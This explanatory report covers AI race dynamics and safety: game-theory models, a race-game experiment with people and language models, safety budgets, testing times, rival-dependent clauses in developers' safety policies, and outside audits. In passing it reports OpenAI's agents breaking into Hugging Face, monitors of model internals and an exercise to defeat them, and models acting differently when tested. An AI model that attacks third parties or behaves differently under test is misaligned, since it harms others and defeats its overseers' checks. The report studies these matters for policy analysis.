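Greater danger doesn't necessarily slow a race either. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers technologies that stay dangerous even after companies stop improving them, so a company weighs the extra risk of its next step against a future that is already uncertain. If a company discounts future income by 5% a year and the existing risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, an extra percentage point of risk reduces the value of its future income by 14%. If the existing risk is 20%, the same increase reduces it by only 4%, because the company has less to lose. *Racing to Ruin* concludes that a race slows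 when each step adds a lot of risk, and that a high but constant risk can't stop it. So a chief executive who thinks the existing danger is very high may have less reason to stop than one who thinks it is low.

### People in an online race game

These models predict what calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and used 338 in their main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company competing for technological supremacy.

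In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 units, worth £2, or the players split the prize if they were level.

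Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

If players had to choose one option for the whole race, they would expect to earn these amounts over an average race of nine rounds:

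| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the players face no real dilemma, because two Unsafe players have a slightly higher expected payoff than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, this simplified version is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other. The actual players had more options, since they could change their choice every round. They could also fall slightly behind on purpose, because losers faced no setback.

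People chose Unsafe 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and more than two-thirds of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups. The difference between 64% and 56% may therefore partly reflect who took part.

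A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were a little more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. People who didn't trust each other would behave this way in an assurance game, though it might also be simple retaliation.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only in some situations, mainly after both players had chosen Safe. Even there, the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In simpler versions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the opponent's last move and of race position both narrowly missed statistical significance. So the experiment offers some evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor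 to another, but little evidence that falling behind causes it.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with language models as players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They compared 340 people with seven models, using 60 sequences of play from each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was closest to the human rate, at 54%.

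Groups with similar averages still played differently. Pham and colleagues compared the sequences with eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, both starting with a round in which both players chose Safe. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fit none of the patterns.

The models may also not have understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Qwen wasn't one of the seven models, so this doesn't show how well they understood the game, only that a model can recall the rules and still often fail to apply them.

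Depending on the model, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points when the researchers described the model's imaginary company executive as willing to take risks instead of very cautious. People's measured taste for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. These results are better evidence of how models respond to prompts than of how competing companies behave.

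Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that danger increases steadily with the number of players when everyone's capability is public, but neither GPT model showed that pattern. These races aren't a fair test of the prediction, though, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

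### Where the models differ from real companies

Most of these models have a finish line, a single winner, or both. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that being first may not bring much advantage because later entrants can learn from a leader's research and mistakes. Where being first matters little, developers are under little pressure to skimp on safety. The more alarming results therefore apply best to a race in which developers expect an early lead to become permanent.

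The models also represent all safety work as slowing a developer down. Some of it does, such as holding back a finished AI system. Other safety work can improve the product, such as making a system follow instructions and not invent facts. Customers will pay for those improvements, so a developer has a commercial reason to make them even in a race, though not to lower risks that customers don't notice.

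Companies aren't single players with a single aim. Their researchers can resign, their investors can demand growth, and governments can change the rules. Askell and colleagues often assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they don't find this plausible. They warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. If everyone assumes that rivals will hurry whenever hurrying is profitable, an assurance game can end just as badly as a prisoner's dilemma.

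Players in the models usually know how much risk they are taking. Participants in the online experiment saw their risk as an exact percentage, along with whether their opponent had just chosen Safe or Unsafe. A developer that cuts a test from six weeks to three doesn't know whether it has added 0.1 or 10 percentage points of risk, and its rivals may not know that it has cut the test.

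## What competition has done to safety budgets, testing and rules

The race models predict that close competition makes developers less careful. Outsiders can check this against what real companies spend on safety, how long they test their AI systems, and which rules they set themselves. The rules are the easiest to study, because anyone can compare one published version with the next. Most of what outsiders know about testing times comes from unnamed staff. Spending is the hardest to study, because each company chooses which figures to release and how to count them.

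### Computing power, money and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The promised amount was fixed, while OpenAI's computing power grew, by the company's own figures, from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. 20% of the 2023 total is about 2% of the 2025 total.

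OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept even that promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received close to its share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike's account is better evidence than most because he wrote under his own name about work he had run, although he joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

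A rival's success had a more visible effect on OpenAI's budget in the winter of 2025–26. After Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests, Altman declared a "code red" in December to improve ChatGPT. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said those not working on language models often got none, or too few to test an idea. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this and said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

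This is good evidence that competition can change a developer's priorities within weeks. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the teams that complained of neglect included those making video and image generators. But some safety research is also long-term work with no immediate product, and a company that rations computing power by its value to the current flagship will tend to give such research less.

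By the summer of 2026, more money was going into safety. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automatic monitoring of its models. Detectors that need little computing power examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful AI agents for review. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports how much computing power this takes. The 20% is an addition to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and it varies a good deal with the workload. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that it doesn't mean OpenAI is giving 20% of its processors to alignment. If the monitored models took up 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring them would take about another 6%.

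OpenAI also reportedly shifted 5–10% of its computing power to safety in 2026. It apparently never delivered the 20% it promised in 2023, which was a share of a much smaller total, so the 2026 shift could easily involve more computing than the Superalignment team ever had.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its processors between customers, safety research and capability research. Moving processors from capability research to safety delays new capabilities and gives safety research more time before they arrive, while moving them from customers leaves those dates unchanged. In the baseline case, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking computing power from customers and using most of it early cuts the chance to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Also cutting capability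 research lowers either result by less than one further percentage point.

If that is roughly right, a developer could do much more for safety without giving up its technical lead, and "we would fall behind" is a weaker excuse than it seems. But Gan's model has one developer and a regulator, with no rival to serve the neglected customers. A real company that rationed its customers' access would lose revenue it needs for its next data centre. The percentages also depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, and nobody has measured that.

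Changes in safety staffing are no easier to interpret. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left, and the company put the safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety. Chen said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about building and launching models, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Safety staff who sit with the model builders may catch problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to say no to their own managers, and the reporting structure doesn't show which effect is larger.

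Anthropic transferred staff to safety and security work in 2026 and says it fixed 18,000 security issues. That number measures work done, and it is hard to interpret without information on how serious the issues were or how many remain. Spending is a more useful measure. Anthropic plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years, matched by the consulting firm Accenture, to expand the supply of independent AI assessors, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). That is $200 million a year, or about a quarter of one percent of the revenue Anthropic was earning in late November. The figure covers one kind of safety work and does not show total safety spending.

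### What departing staff say

People who resign over safety have seen budgets and meetings that outsiders haven't. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it neared AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. Jon Benton and Jacob Coxon both left Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety. Benton accused AI companies of underinvesting in it.

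These people chose to leave, so their views probably differ from those of the colleagues who stayed. Some are also campaigners. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reported that Coxon and Kokotajlo joined more than a hundred protesters outside Anthropic's office on the day its shares began trading, and that Coxon called there for a ban on recursive self-improvement. None of the four has published accounts that would let an outsider quantify underinvestment. Their testimony is most useful where it is specific, as Leike's was about computing power.

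It also depends on whether staff are free to speak. OpenAI dropped its terms that barred criticism of the company in May 2024, after they became public. Anthropic now promises that no non-disparagement agreement will stop staff from raising safety concerns.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a broader accusation in a lawsuit filed in November, alleging that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has ruled on these claims, but a trial could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, which would be stronger evidence than anonymous interviews.

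### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing, most of them unnamed. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The sources blamed competition, and OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. A few days later, according to The Decoder, the company published a new safety framework that relied more on automated tests, backed by in-depth reviews.

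Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so fewer days don't necessarily mean less testing. But automated tests help least with dangers nobody has thought of yet, because somebody has to decide what to test for. The discovery made two months into testing GPT-4 is a reason to worry about such dangers. A developer could address this worry by publishing when in each test period its testers found the serious problems. If they were still finding important problems in the last few days, the period was too short.

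Anthropic's original policy required a full round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. It also required a new round after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that combines the size of a training run with improvements in methods.

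The explanation is reasonable, since two careful rounds a year can reveal more than four hurried ones. But a company that misses a deadline by three days could also keep the deadline and hire more testers. Anthropic disclosed these shortfalls voluntarily, and a company that reviewed itself less honestly would have looked better.

Outsiders can measure more exactly when companies publish safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In May xAI missed its own deadline for finishing a safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July, claiming it was the most intelligent model in the world, and published a safety report in August. As a result, hundreds of thousands of people or more were using the models before any outsider could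 check the developer's reasoning. The companies may have run safety tests in private, so the delays don't prove that they skipped them.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that wants tighter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade developers on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and none of the other five companies got above a D. The panel relies heavily on what each company publishes or tells it, so the grades partly reflect openness. They also predate the incidents of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI scored best even though they were furthest ahead, which suggests that the pressure of being ahead isn't the main thing separating careful companies from careless ones. The grades don't show how careful the leaders would have been without rivals.

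### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter ones for more dangerous models. As later quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

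A year later Anthropic added a footnote allowing it to lower its safeguards if an ordinary competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted clauses with a similar purpose in early 2025.

| Developer and date | What a rival's conduct may change | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
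| Anthropic, September 2023 | Restrictions may loosen if a reckless actor is about to cause a catastrophe | Extreme emergency; consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Required safeguards may fall if a rival crosses a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Admit the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Use of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None in the clause itself |
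| OpenAI, April 2025 | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, announce it, add no meaningful risk, stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The strictest standards bind only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably careful | Publish a comparison with rivals if their risks help to justify going ahead |

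OpenAI attached the most detailed conditions, but it judges for itself whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. An advantage of the clause is that OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards, while a developer with no clause might relax them under the same pressure and tell nobody.

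All these clauses are based on the assumption that a precaution matters less when rivals don't take it. For misuse, that is often true. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will go to whichever model is easiest to trick, so one company's excellent filters do little good if a rival's equally capable model has none. It is much less true of accidents inside a company. If four rivals each run a 10% risk of losing control of a system, and the risks are independent, a fifth developer that lets its own risk rise from 2% to 10% raises the chance of at least one such accident from 36% to 41%. If the other four had kept their risks to 2%, the same lapse would have raised it from 10% to 17%. The increase is smaller when rivals are careless, but not by enough to excuse the lapse. A well-designed clause would therefore let rivals' conduct affect protections against misuse but not the rules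 for containing and monitoring the company's own models, a distinction that none of the clauses in the table makes.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. Version 2.2 (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide standards on its own.

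Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy adopts the careful developer's argument from 2015 and relies on the same premises, including that Anthropic is safer than whoever would overtake it.

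Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause also assumes that the pause would be long or its lead short. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation. It loosened its commitments just as they were becoming harder to satisfy. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, it had said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that the model wasn't pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic promised to publish reports on that danger anyway.

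Anthropic had done something similar on a smaller scale in May 2025. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to need its third level of safeguards, the company narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees who could steal a model didn't significantly affect the risks in question. That may be correct, but making the change so close to a launch invites suspicion.

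*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, stresses that the rewrite lowered none of Anthropic's existing protections. But the new policy turned an eventual requirement for security strong enough to resist very capable attackers into a recommendation for the industry. In exchange, Anthropic must publish risk reports every three to six months and submit some of them to outside review. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals' risks, it must say so, describe how its safeguards compare with theirs, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company.

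Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was demanding and measurable: to build, by January 2027, an automated system that would find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026. Another goal, which it declared achieved in April, was only to launch some ambitious security projects. Since Anthropic chooses the goals and marks the results, a high rate of success is weak evidence of safety.

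Some observers thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes people who follow the company closely and now regard developers' safety commitments as worthless. He thinks it is oversimplified, but not wrong, to say that Anthropic cut its commitments because of competition. Anthropic's reasoning leaves out the harm done by this loss of trust. Cooperation in an assurance game depends on trust, and rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a developer can rewrite when it starts to constrain it.

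### What the new rules require now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do, and the contents list of version 3.4, which took effect in July, still includes one. Under the February wording, two situations can oblige the company to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

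If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their level of safety before going on. Anthropic also promises that if a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to catch up, but will not necessarily wait.

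These conditions began to matter in practice on 10 November, when Anthropic treated the threshold for accelerating AI research as already reached in a stock market filing, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo. Yet neither of the promises to delay seems to apply. Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead, because OpenAI's best public model was level with its own that month. It also could not easily have strong evidence that every close competitor is careful. OpenAI complains that it has to make costly decisions about safety without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

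The appendix therefore requires the most of Anthropic when it is far ahead or its rivals are careful, and the least when several developers are level and can't see one another's safeguards. In many of the race models, that second situation is especially dangerous. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it postponed some training this autumn. But the postponement was voluntary, and a later management could decide differently without breaking any rule.

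OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after finding that Astra might have reached the framework's critical level of cyber capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September it wrote that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines for this and describes a full safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

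On 18 November OpenAI followed with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containment during research, monitoring during internal use, protection against misuse after release, and incident handling. It extends safety rules to the period before release, which earlier frameworks covered only lightly and in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A rule that stops training sets a developer back further in the race than one that delays a launch, because a developer with a finished but unreleased model can still use it to build the next. OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals would therefore matter more if it also covered the new rules for training.

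### How much of this is due to competition

The best evidence that competition weakened a safety rule is Anthropic's own explanation. The company attributed the change to a collective action problem, and in a statement to Business Insider it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Companies are usually reluctant to admit that rivals made them drop a promise, but blaming competitors is also easier than saying that the promise was badly designed or too expensive, so the admission isn't conclusive. Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he thinks the race to the top can counteract it.

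Anthropic's prospectus similarly warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, quotes the passage. The statement is more credible than a blog post because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk, and the warning doesn't show that Anthropic ever cut a safety measure for this reason. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worries that being a public company will add to the pressure.

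Competition was not the only influence on safety budgets in 2026. OpenAI's safety effort rose sharply between June and August, although it had no fewer rivals. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August changes to the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence of Astra's abilities. The company also said it was tightening standards more generally, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported Glaese as saying that researchers would have to wait as long as it took to bring training runs up to the new requirements.

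Laws also influence developers, and OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. Customers create pressure for both speed and safety, since they want new models quickly but won't give an agent access to their systems if they expect it to attack someone else's.

To separate these causes, an outsider would need consistent figures for what each developer spent on safety before and after a rival's major release. Companies don't agree on what to count, since some safety work also makes a model easier to sell, and monitoring protects the company's secrets as well as the public. A company could double its reported safety budget by relabelling existing work.

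Public companies must follow common rules when they report revenue, and since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 many American ones have also needed an independent auditor to verify their financial controls. The Korea Times' commentary proposes similar rules for critical AI safety controls, which would show whether the controls work. Companies would also have to report the share of computing power they give to safety research with no immediate commercial use, and the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, to show whether competition weakens the controls.

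## What developers cannot see about one another

Auditors could count a developer's processors and the days it spent on testing, but they couldn't use those figures to confirm its claim that safety justifies its speed. That claim combines six others, some much harder to check than the rest.

### Six claims in one

Suppose a developer says it built its newest model quickly so that its researchers could find the dangers before a careless rival built something similar. Its case then depends on:

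1. what the system can do;
2. how the system tends to behave when it has a choice;
3. how well the safeguards would stop the system, or someone misusing it, from causing harm;
4. whether staff followed the company's safety procedures;
5. whether the leaders intend to put safety first when it costs them money or first place;
6. what would have happened if the developer had gone slower or never existed.

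A company can do well in one of these areas and poorly in another. For example, its staff can follow every procedure and still train a badly behaved model, or its leaders can mean well while its safeguards are weak.

The table shows how far different observers can check each claim. The inspector is an outsider whom the company has given wide access to its staff, records and unreleased models.

| Claim | The public | A rival | An inspector | The developer itself |
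|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Mostly, after release | Mostly, after release | Mostly, even before release | Mostly |
| How it tends to behave | Partly, after release | Partly, after release | Partly | Partly |
| How good the safeguards are | Only those on public products | Only those on public products | Mostly, if allowed to attack them | Mostly, against kinds of attack it knows |
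| Whether staff followed procedures | Only where the rules require publication | Only where the rules require publication | Yes, if the records are complete | Yes |
| What the leaders intend | Only by inference from their actions | Only by inference from their actions | By inference, with private documents to help | Each leader knows only his or her own present intentions |
| What would have happened otherwise | No | Only its own likely response | No | No |

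A rival sees little more than the public does, although it may learn something from the people it hires. Its one advantage is in the last row, because OpenAI's leaders can judge better than Anthropic's whether OpenAI would have moved more slowly if Anthropic had never existed. But they have a stake in the answer, and they would be guessing about a situation they never faced.

METR has already done some of the work described in the inspector's column. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Featured Research* also lists a March 2026 exercise in which it tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. By contrast, METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series without the companies' involvement, which is possible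 because anyone can download the weights.

Even a good inspector relies partly on what the company says. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its 2025 release, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Inspectors also can't observe what would have happened otherwise, because the company has no records of events that never took place.

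### Why outsiders see so little

Public rankings cover only released models. If a developer finishes a model in July and releases it in November, outsiders learn four months late what it can do. That delay is more than twice the median stay in first place. Two companies that look level may therefore be months apart, and neither can be sure which is ahead.

Procedures are mostly private too. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that, in the weeks between the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's safety report on it, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for safety at all.

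Written rules are easier to check, but someone has to compare every version. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level by the time one of its models reached the third. Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promise was no longer in the policy. Anthropic replied that the current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the policy didn't contain the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. The company's main list of changes didn't mention that the promise had been removed, although a linked document showing the edits did.

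Even full access to a model wouldn't settle how well it behaves, because there is no accepted measure of alignment. In December 2024 Karnofsky endorsed a description of AI risk management as "still in its infancy", and contrasted it with industries such as nuclear power, where operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. Capability tests usually have right answers, but a test of behaviour has to represent all the situations in which a model will be used, including ones its designers haven't imagined.

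Rare faults are hard to find even when testers know what to look for. Suppose a model ignores a restriction in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of missing the fault, but a company that gives its agents a million tasks a day would have about 100 violations each day. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

Companies can't rely on one another's statements to fill these gaps, because each has reasons to mislead. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this problem between countries in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war harms both sides, two countries should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But each knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and can hope for better terms by exaggerating them, so neither can rely on the other's claims. AI developers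 may want to exaggerate to some audiences and understate to others. A company has reason to tell investors that its models are extremely capable, to tell regulators that they are manageable, and to praise its safeguards to both.

People disagree even about whether the companies' warnings are sincere. In October 2025 David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would benefit the company. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, writing that long experience of judging corporate claims had convinced him that Clark and Amodei weren't faking. But a manipulative company could issue the same warnings as a sincere one, so the warnings alone can't show whether a company is sincere.

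Some of the evidence a developer could publish would also help its rivals. To prove that its research had sped up, a company might have to reveal which methods worked. Publishing only a result, as OpenAI did with the log-perplexity of its models, reveals less to rivals but also gives outsiders less to check.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some information than for other information. Disclosing a training method can help a rival catch up, but disclosing how often staff skipped a required approval can't. Details of a weak safeguard could help attackers, but an inspector could report how many weaknesses it found without describing them. In some race models, developers take fewer risks when they know less about one another's capabilities. That doesn't justify hiding precautions, because developers in an assurance game need to see that their rivals are taking care.

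Outsiders can try to infer what companies keep secret from what they publish. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

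Revenue can also mislead because the industry's total can grow faster even when no individual company does. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's increasing share of the total would by itself raise the combined growth rate.

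### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far better evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

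Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic showed it. The material included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, code counts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic also let METR interview the two researchers METR thought knew most about measuring how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

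METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one version of the analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make its later growth look faster, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

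Taking everything into account, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. Progress that once took a year would take about nine months at 1.3 times the old pace and four months at three times, so a safety team preparing for the next model would need very different schedules in the two cases.

Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. He writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three recent unreleased models, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October.

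METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called the figure substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. To measure AI's share directly, Anthropic would have to run comparable research without AI, which METR had already found hard to arrange on a much smaller scale. In an experiment that METR (2026) described in February, some developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This can make AI look less useful than it is, because it may help most on the missing tasks.

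### Why METR gave staff surveys little weight

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR said the interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but hard to interpret.

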